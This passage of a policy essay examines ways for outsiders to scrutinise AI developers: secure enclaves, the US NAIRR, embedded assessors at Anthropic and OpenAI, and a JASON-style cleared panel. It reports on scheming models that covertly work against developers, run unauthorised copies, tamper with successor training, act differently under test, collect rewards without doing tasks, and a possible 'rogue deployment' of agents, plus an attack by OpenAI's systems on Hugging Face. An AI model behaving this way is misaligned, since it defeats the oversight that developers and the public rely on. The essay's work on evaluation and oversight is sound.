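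It should therefore divide a study according to what each part could reveal. Many researchers could work on a model's internals in the enclave after a fairly light check, because they couldn't take the weights out, though they would learn something about the developer's methods. Only one or two people would read the scoring rule, after a much deeper check.

### The US National AI Research Resource

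An enclave solves the problem of secrecy, but academics who want to study large models are also short of computing power. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's attempt to supply it. In 2020 Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, to set up a task force to plan the NAIRR. The task force had twelve members from government, universities and private organisations.

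The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with $750 million invested every two years to keep the equipment up to date. The organisation running daily operations would need another $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a trillion-parameter model.

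The plan divided NAIRR into two zones. NAIRR-Open would serve ordinary research and teaching, and NAIRR-Secure would consist of one or more enclaves for legally protected material, such as health records and sensitive but unclassified government information. The task force recommended the Five Safes as a guide to security.

In January 2024 the NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations (*Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF). The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead the secure part, now called NAIRR Secure. As part of its contribution, the Department of Energy postponed the retirement of Summit, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, until October 2024 (*DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure*, 2024). Researchers on Summit could also use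 CITADEL, a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for analysing veterans' health records without exposing them.

Most of the demand for secure work seems to come from medicine. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools and partners with NAIRR, says in *Two Years In* that the overwhelming majority of the proposals it receives involve healthcare data. Other partners may see a different mix, but the contributions to NAIRR Secure that the NSF lists are also mostly about health records.

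The NSF invited bids in September 2025 for an operations centre, to replace the pilot with something permanent. Its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered up to $35 million over five years. The centre runs the website where researchers find resources, coordinates the organisations that supply them and sets security requirements for users. The money doesn't cover buying or running the computers that researchers use, or choosing which resources NAIRR offers.

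*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award and will run the operations centre with a partner in Texas. The award averages $7 million a year, about 12% of what the task force thought an operating organisation would need. The two jobs aren't identical, and other agencies and companies fund the actual resources. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate $100 million NSF programme that will initially support ten regional hubs. Even so, NAIRR is much smaller than the task force intended.

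The pilot has still grown. It served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, and Bruch puts the total at about 900 after two and a half years.

### What developers contribute to NAIRR

NAIRR supplies computing time, datasets, software, training and access to some models. The NSF publishes what each partner committed during the pilot phase, including five large AI developers:

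| Developer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society; up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude through an API for ten researchers on climate-related projects |
| Google | Licences for its Colab programming notebooks, public datasets, and help with competitions and adversarial testing of models |
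| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models, within the limits of their licences |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, and access to models that include OpenAI's |

None of these commitments includes an unpublished training method. Collaboration with Meta or Google might lead to informal conversations about methods, but neither company promised any. Two smaller partners do help outsiders learn how to train models. The Allen Institute for AI offers open training data and software, and EleutherAI offers expertise in using its training library. These are open to everyone, so they aren't sensitive know-how. As far as the public list shows, no developer shares sensitive know-how through NAIRR.

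NAIRR can still help a researcher who wants to study a secret method. If a published method resembles it, she could use NAIRR's computers to train several pairs of small models, one in each pair with the published method and one without, and run her hint test on them. She would control the whole experiment, so she wouldn't have to trust a developer's description of the pairs. She would learn about that type of training, but not whether the developer's own version has the same effect in a much larger model.

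NSF's examples suggest that NAIRR suits this kind of work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at Northeastern University that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. In another project, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found a new security risk.

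NAIRR Secure could in principle hold a developer's training records, since the task force wanted its enclaves to handle several kinds of sensitive material. The developer would first have to trust a public body with secrets it now keeps from almost everyone. The rules for checking outputs would also have to protect the developer's methods as well as patients' privacy.

### How public resources vet their users

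Other countries also have public computing programmes. OpenMined mentions Britain's AI Research Resource, which began taking proposals in July 2025; a European network of 19 "AI factories"; and an Indian programme with more than 18,000 graphics chips. In the United States, the Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which Bruch describes as a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The deputy director of NAIRR's operations centre says the centre is aligned with the mission and will give more researchers access to the computing and data they need. The mission's purpose is to use AI for science, so it isn't obviously meant for researchers who want to examine how companies train their models.

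The task force planned light vetting for NAIRR users. Most would have to be in the United States and belong to a university, non-profit, federal agency or small business with certain federal grants. To get about $1,000 worth of computing, an applicant would fill in a simple form confirming eligibility and describing the project, and staff would answer within two weeks. Expert panels would meet every quarter to judge larger requests. All users would take annual training on privacy and civil rights. OpenMined found that reviewers in the pilot's first year were slow and rejected some proposals without clear recourse, but it saw significant improvements in the second year.

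These rules are designed to share out scarce computing fairly. They would stop an ineligible applicant and probably a poor proposal, but they wouldn't identify a competent scientist who planned to pass secrets to a rival company.

The ONS enclave is a better model for know-how because its vetting covers the place of work as well as the people. Britain's Research Accreditation Panel makes sure projects, researchers and the organisations that process the data all meet its standards, as the UK Data Service's *Apply to access ONS data* explains. An accredited researcher is also eligible to use other enclaves under the same law, so she doesn't have to start again with each host.

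A similar panel for AI could inspect an enclave's logins, network connections and output checks before the first visitor arrived. UK Biobank's platform would have failed such an inspection because it had no output check.

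## Placing outside assessors inside a company

An enclave works well for a researcher who already knows which records would answer her question. Other problems become apparent only when someone sees how a developer trains, uses and monitors its models from day to day, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded assessors, who work inside the company.

### What tests of a finished model miss

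Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that isn't enough. Apollo studies "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers.

Companies use their models internally, often long before release. A badly aligned model could run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, before any outsider has access. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs and how staff respond to alarms. A tester with access only to the model can't see any of this. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

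Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Apollo, tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument. But METR came to a similar view of the danger after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Nobody could have made this assessment from the public versions of the models alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without humans knowing.

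### Two pledges and an accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage on evaluators in full). The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for other developers to do the same.

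Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with his own pledge of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) dates the pledge to 12 September.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Altman's or Amodei's, because a company could arguably keep it by paying a firm to test a finished model.

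Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings.

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

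Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR says in its two reports of 5 November that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them, which is a broader right than the October announcement described. METR may have done that work under separate terms, but someone who had read only the announcement would have expected fewer redactions. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

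Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

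Gyges had argued in September, before the team started, that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

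METR's record is some evidence against the charge about independence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, it objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. METR's November finding about the warning threshold was also critical, even though the team was already inside by then. Friendly ties could still affect which problems METR looks for, and a few reports can't rule that out.

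The staffing problem may become less serious, since METR raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire builds tools for looking inside them. The table draws on announcements by Apollo and Transluce, and on OpenAI's descriptions of its pilots with METR and Goodfire.

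| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how good are its monitors? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? |
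| What they can see | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers | Model internals | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models with unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| What they can publish | Two reports, after redactions | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Findings, after redactions | One report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

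A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and models sometimes learn to collect the reward without doing the task.

Apollo's pilot comes closest to what the researcher in the earlier example needs, because it covers training records and unreleased checkpoints. She could search these for signs that the scoring rule had rewarded hidden reasoning, though she would still need matched pairs of models to prove it.

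OpenAI has the same protocols for all four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually means a wait before someone moves between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that assessors don't soften their reports in the hope of a job.

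The details are clearest for Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices. OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A disagreement goes first to a contact person, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly.

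Six weeks is about 30 working days, minus the Christmas holidays. That should still be more than the 20-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for testing a model from outside, but Transluce also has to read internal tests and documents in that time. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Who pays

Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research, by contrast, usually asks to be paid a fair market rate, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work where payment depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.

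An assessor that charges the company may be reluctant to upset it, while one that works unpaid needs donors and may have to keep its studies short. Both policies seem reasonable, as long as readers know whether the company paid.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its pilot looks much like contract work. OpenAI's description supports this view, since it names OpenAI's researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. The pilot may well make the models safer, but it is closer to helping OpenAI's safety work than to checking it.

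### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask for redactions to every report. Under its agreement with Apollo, these may cover confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete version.

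Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will study at least one. This restriction matters more than the redactions, because a main reason for embedding assessors was that models can do harm inside a company before anyone outside has seen them. If Transluce finds deception in an internal model, the committee will learn about it but the public won't, so the public report could look favorable while omitting the most worrying result.

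An assessor can't publish what an employee tells her in conversation on that person's word alone. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor over coffee that a monitor was switched off for three weeks in the autumn. She can publish this if she finds independent proof, for example in the monitor's records, or if OpenAI gives a formal confirmation, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, she can report that and explain how it limits her conclusions.

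The engineer also has to be someone OpenAI has approved for such conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This is partly reasonable, because gossip can be wrong and an engineer may not know which facts are secret. But an engineer who wants to report something her managers would rather keep quiet is the least likely to speak once the company has been told.

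### The right to describe one's own limits

OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

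An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that one model in five has a serious hidden problem, that an assessor with broad access finds such a problem 80% of the time, and that one with narrow access finds it 30% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has the problem despite a clean report is then:

- with broad access, (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%
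- with narrow access, (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

So the first clean report lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 5%, while the second barely changes it. Both reports might say "we found no serious problem", and a reader could tell them apart only if the assessors were free to say what they had and hadn't seen.

The right also discourages a company from refusing access, because readers will hear about the refusal. However, it can't replace missing evidence. Readers of METR's November report knew how much Anthropic had removed, but they couldn't check METR's reasoning and had to decide how far to trust it.

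### Is this what Altman promised?

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks talking to staff is important because it shows outside researchers what they have overlooked.

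OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance to key safety claims.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for limiting access to what each assessment needs. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could accidentally carry ideas between the two rivals. Assessors are also targets. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but an organisation that holds two developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers.

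However, giving evaluators only the access they need works only when someone can specify the question first. Amodei's pledge described a standing role, in which evaluators check whether a company keeps its commitments and report incidents. Nobody can list in advance which records will reveal the next incident. OpenAI's agreements are closer to a set of jobs, each with its own question. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators, drew this distinction to explain why he thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise.

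Mowshowitz is probably right to welcome the pilots and still say they don't meet Altman's pledge. The assessors are credible, and OpenAI wasn't forced to admit them. The pilots plausibly satisfy the White House accord, the commitment OpenAI cites, but four scoped studies aren't the employee-like access Altman pledged.

### A dispute over the scope

Narrow access is defensible only if it is wide enough to answer the agreed question, and Apollo soon complained that its access was not. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had taken the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the access OpenAI had initially intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while the two were still negotiating. Faisal (2026), in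 *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports both statements and says that talks were continuing on 5 December.

Apollo had set out to examine whether:

- training encourages models to subvert their developers' control
- testing can provoke them to do so
- they have done so during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If Meinke has described the offer correctly, Apollo could comment on the training of only one model and would have little basis for a claim about internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to.

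Outsiders can't tell who is right, partly because OpenAI's announcement was vague. OpenAI offered Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" training data, and each side can read those words in its own favour. A list of named models, training runs and record systems would have left less to argue about. Apollo's right to describe the pilot's limits was valuable here, because without it the public might have learned of the narrow scope only from the final report, or not at all. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

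### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety employees, including Korbak. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The company accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside safety evaluator without following established procedures. TechCrunch reported in October that the evaluator was METR and that the researchers denied misconduct. The three published an open letter and have since said they worry that OpenAI is backing away from embedded evaluation.

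The public record doesn't settle whether they broke the rules. A company has to be able to discipline people who give away secrets, and a well-meaning evaluator may still have insecure computers. But Korbak's job included dealing with evaluators who were investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that job requires passing on information that the company wouldn't publish. Whether sharing it broke the rules depends on what the procedures allowed.

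Whoever is right, other employees will have noticed that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an evaluator. They will hesitate to volunteer information, even to an assessor working on site with the company's permission. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues helps, but a written promise not to punish anyone for speaking to the team in good faith would help more.

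### Evaluators required by law

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require evaluators inside frontier developers, make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, and let the government block risky training.

A legal duty would answer Gyges's objection about authority, since it would stop a company from ending an assessment because it disliked the results. It would also bind developers that have made no pledge. A dispute like the one between Apollo and OpenAI could go to a regulator instead of being argued on social media.

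OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, according to Faisal. The company says that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations. But the government could set the terms and leave the evaluations to organisations such as METR and Apollo, provided that it had enough technical staff to judge a dispute over access.

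A law that required companies to host evaluators could still fail if it didn't say what they may see, because a developer could comply while giving them very little access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Lawmakers would also have to decide who chooses the evaluators. If each developer picks its own, the law would do little to prevent it from choosing friendly ones.

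### What to look for in the agreement

A reader can judge an embedded assessment largely by its terms, even before the first report appears. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum has drawn up for the minimum conditions of independent evaluation. Common headings make agreements easier to compare. These are the terms that matter most:

- **Scope.** The agreement should name the models, training runs and record systems that the assessors can use. It should also say who decides on requests for more. Words like "selected" and "relevant" leave that to the company.
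- **Choice of staff.** The company may need to screen individuals, but only on stated grounds such as security and conflicts of interest. Having criticised the company shouldn't be one of them.
- **Conversations.** Assessors should be able to talk to any employee who is willing, without telling the company first. Employees need protection if they speak honestly and stay within written rules.
- **Redactions.** The company should have no veto. It should be able to remove only material in categories that both sides fixed beforehand. "Any non-public information" is hardly a limit, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public.
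- **Internal models.** If assessors can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally, they should at least be able to say publicly whether they found a serious problem in one.
- **Delay.** A company needs time to repair a flaw that attackers could use. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that have a specific, feasible fix, and treats flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category. Any delay should have an end date, or the company could hold back a report by never finishing the repair.
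- **The right to describe limits.** Assessors should be free to report refused requests, redactions and statements the company wouldn't confirm, and to say how each affected their conclusions.
- **Money and jobs.** The assessor should disclose who pays, whether its staff hold shares in the company, and how long they must wait before taking a job there.
- **Disputes and endings.** Someone who doesn't report to the company's managers should hear complaints. If the company ends the assessment early, the assessors should be free to say so and to publish what they have found.

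## Convening a standing panel of cleared scientists

Embedded assessors usually see one company's secrets, and only for as long as that company agrees. A government could instead keep a panel of scientists cleared and give them questions as they arise. The United States has done this since about 1960 with JASON, whose mostly academic members advise it on classified matters. JASON has mainly studied the government's own secrets, so an AI version would need to be adapted to handle companies' secrets.

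### How JASON works

Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, an opinionated but detailed history, traces JASON to a complaint about pay. In the late 1950s, physicists spent their summers consulting for the Pentagon through defence contractors, who earned twice as much from the work as the physicists did. A few of the physicists planned to start their own company, but Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize, persuaded them to join the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, instead. The founders invited physicists they knew, and about 80% accepted. Seven of the first members, roughly a third, later won Nobel Prizes.

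JASON's members still choose new members. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, considers this the main protection for JASON's independence, because an administration can't skew a study by appointing its political allies. Members keep their university jobs. They also hold their clearances continuously, so they can start on a classified question without waiting months for a background investigation.

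In the early years, JASON's members heard classified briefings each spring, chose their own topics, and met for six weeks in the summer to work on them. Summer is still the main season, but a government agency, called the sponsor, now commissions and pays for most studies. A contractor handles the administration, and for years this has been MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a Pentagon notice from May 2026, the contractor hosts at least four meetings a year for about 70 members and coordinates the final reports. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) adds that the contractor also manages clearances, some at the highest levels, and runs a SCIF.

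Most JASON reports are classified or otherwise restricted, though some have a public version. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group POGO, put the output in 2019 at 12 to 15 reports a year and the cost at about $7 million, or roughly half a million dollars a report. Some reviews cost far less. A former State Department official paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its backers said would fit the power of a small atomic bomb into a hand grenade. The members found fatal flaws in the proposal, and Congress soon ended the programme.

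### Checking how long plutonium lasts

JASON's best-known review of this kind concerned the "pit" of a nuclear weapon, a sphere or shell of plutonium that conventional explosives compress to start the chain reaction. About one plutonium atom in 30,000 decays each year, or roughly 0.3% over a century. Weapon designers worried about this small change because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains, each decay knocks nearby atoms out of place and leaves a helium atom behind. Enough damage might crack the metal, and the helium might form bubbles that weaken it. If the pit then released too little energy, the rest of the bomb would fail.

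The weapons laboratories had studied how long plutonium pits last, but one of them, Los Alamos, would also make new pits if the old ones wore out, so the government had JASON check the laboratories' findings. In 2006 JASON concluded that most pits "have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years." The pits now in the stockpile are about 37 to 48 years old (Spaulding, 2026, *The U.S. government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*).

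This is close to what an AI panel would have to do. The evidence came from secret weapons research, but the answer was a number of years, which the government could publish without helping anyone build a bomb.

The finding weakened one argument for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the government was then planning. The Federation of American Scientists predicted that the finding wouldn't change much, because the group thought the programme's real purpose was to keep weapons factories running. That prediction has been fairly accurate for pits. In 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year, and in 2019 Congress required it to have that capacity. But the review gave critics something to cite, and correspondence from Senator Warren's office about the management of pit production still refers to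 it.

JASON has returned to the question twice:

| Year | What JASON found about ageing | What it advised on making pits | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Most types should last at least a century | No call for new pits on grounds of age | Critics of replacement warheads |
| 2019 | Laboratories hadn't given research on ageing enough priority | Restore production "as expeditiously as possible" | NNSA, to justify its production plans |
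| 2026 | Plutonium is ageing slowly and present weapons still perform | Establish capacity that "may be needed" for future problems | Critics of rapid production |

Congress ordered the latest study, and JASON finished its summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), on 25 March 2026. The summary's title includes the word "Unclassified", but NNSA blacked out every finding in the version it released in July. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had requested the document and opposes rapid pit production, suggested in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that the agency might be suppressing science that conflicted with its programme. NNSA released the full summary on 7 August but has withheld the report behind it (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*).

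The finding undercut the agency's case for urgency on a programme in which one factory alone is provisionally estimated to cost $25 billion. JASON can therefore reach conclusions its sponsor dislikes, but whether anyone hears them in time depends partly on the sponsor.

### Vietnam and the exposure that followed

JASON's work on the Vietnam War did the group lasting harm. In the mid-1960s its members studied the American bombing of North Vietnam and concluded that it was futile, since the North Vietnamese repaired the damage as fast as the bombers caused it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, then became interested in a physical barrier across the enemy's supply routes. The members thought a wall would be pointless and proposed scattering noisemakers and sensors along the trails instead, so that a computer centre could locate troops and call in air strikes.

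McNamara approved this "electronic barrier" before the members thought it was ready. The sensors proved unreliable, and the Air Force resented taking directions from computer operators. But a Marine officer later testified that sensors had halved American casualties in the siege of Khe Sanh.

Some members had also heard a senior officer muse about using a nuclear weapon "from time to time". Without being asked, JASON members wrote a secret technical report on why nuclear weapons wouldn't help. POGO quotes Seymour Deitchman of the Institute for Defense Analyses as saying that, as far as he knew, such talk stopped after the report. This is one man's recollection, and other officials had their own reasons to reject the idea.

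The public learned of JASON through the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, according to a Federation of American Scientists review of Ann Finkbeiner's book on the group. Protesters called members baby killers outside their homes, and somebody set fire to one member's garage. At Columbia University, 49 faculty members signed a petition demanding that JASON members there leave either the group or the university. Many members quietly quit, and the group's output suffered.

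Secrecy made this worse, because the report against nuclear weapons stayed classified until 2002 and members couldn't point to it when people accused them of serving the war. JASON had also designed a weapon system of its own, beyond judging other people's plans. An AI panel could avoid that by assessing training methods but never proposing better ones. If it did propose them, its members would have a stake in the technology they were supposed to check, and academics who dislike a military or commercial use of it would have good reason to blame them.

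### The 2019 crisis

JASON had already lost a sponsor in 2002, when it refused to let DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, appoint three new members. DARPA ended its contract, and another Pentagon research office took over the funding.

Seventeen years later that office also tried to end the arrangement. It had been preparing to award the next contract, but on 28 March 2019, two days before the old one ran out, it cancelled the competition. According to an official quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, the office offered to pay for a single study instead. Ending the contract would have affected the whole government, because other agencies commissioned their studies through it.

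The Pentagon said the cancellation made "economic sense", but JASON cost about 0.001% of the department's $700 billion budget, so saving money is a weak explanation. Palladium blames Michael Griffin, the undersecretary in charge, who had clashed with JASON over missile defence in the 1980s. That is plausible, but the official who described the cancellation didn't know the reason for it, and nobody has produced direct evidence of Griffin's motive.

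NNSA had three JASON studies planned or under way and didn't want to lose them. *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (Defense News, 2019) reports that NNSA's head praised JASON's work at a congressional hearing in April. On 25 April NNSA stepped in with a short-term contract, which *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (Physics World, 2019) says would last until the end of January 2020. The Federation of American Scientists reports that members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Pentagon on 3 May asking for a permanent solution.

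The rescue became a $5 million deal, and in January 2020 NNSA extended it for up to a year, Defense Daily reported. Congress directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million to cover overheads.

By 2026 the Pentagon was again in charge of the main JASON contract, which was due to expire on 27 August. In May it issued a notice asking which research centres wanted to manage the group next. It limited the competition to university-affiliated and federally funded centres because it wanted unbiased research. The notice shows that the Pentagon planned to keep JASON going, but not who won the contract or on what terms.

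JASON survived because an agency needed its studies and because, after sixty years of work, it had supporters in Congress. A new AI panel might have neither advantage. Other advisory groups did not survive. President Nixon disbanded his science advisory committee in 1972 after some members publicly opposed a supersonic airliner. The Navy ended its research advisory committee after 73 years, around the time of the JASON crisis.

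A panel whose sponsor can end it is independent only while the sponsor tolerates it, and a sponsor that steps in to save a panel can raise doubts about the panel's advice. JASON (2019) sent NNSA its letter about plutonium on 23 November 2019, when the group depended on an NNSA contract to continue. The letter urged the country to restore pit production quickly, which NNSA wanted, and less than seven weeks later the agency extended the contract. There's no evidence that one led to the other, and the same letter criticised the neglect of research on plutonium ageing. But readers had no way to check whether the two were connected, and secure funding would have removed the doubt.

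### What exists for AI

By 2019, JASON had written an unclassified report on how the Pentagon might use AI. In 2020 it advised the Census Bureau on secure computation, which lets people analyse data without seeing all of it. The Census study is relevant to how to build an enclave. Neither study covered a frontier developer's secret training methods.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the nearest proposal to an AI JASON. It recommends that federally funded research centres, including ones run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, act as independent assessors in a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A presidential order, EO 14409, set up the process in June 2026. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they release it to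 selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, which the paper argues leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes.

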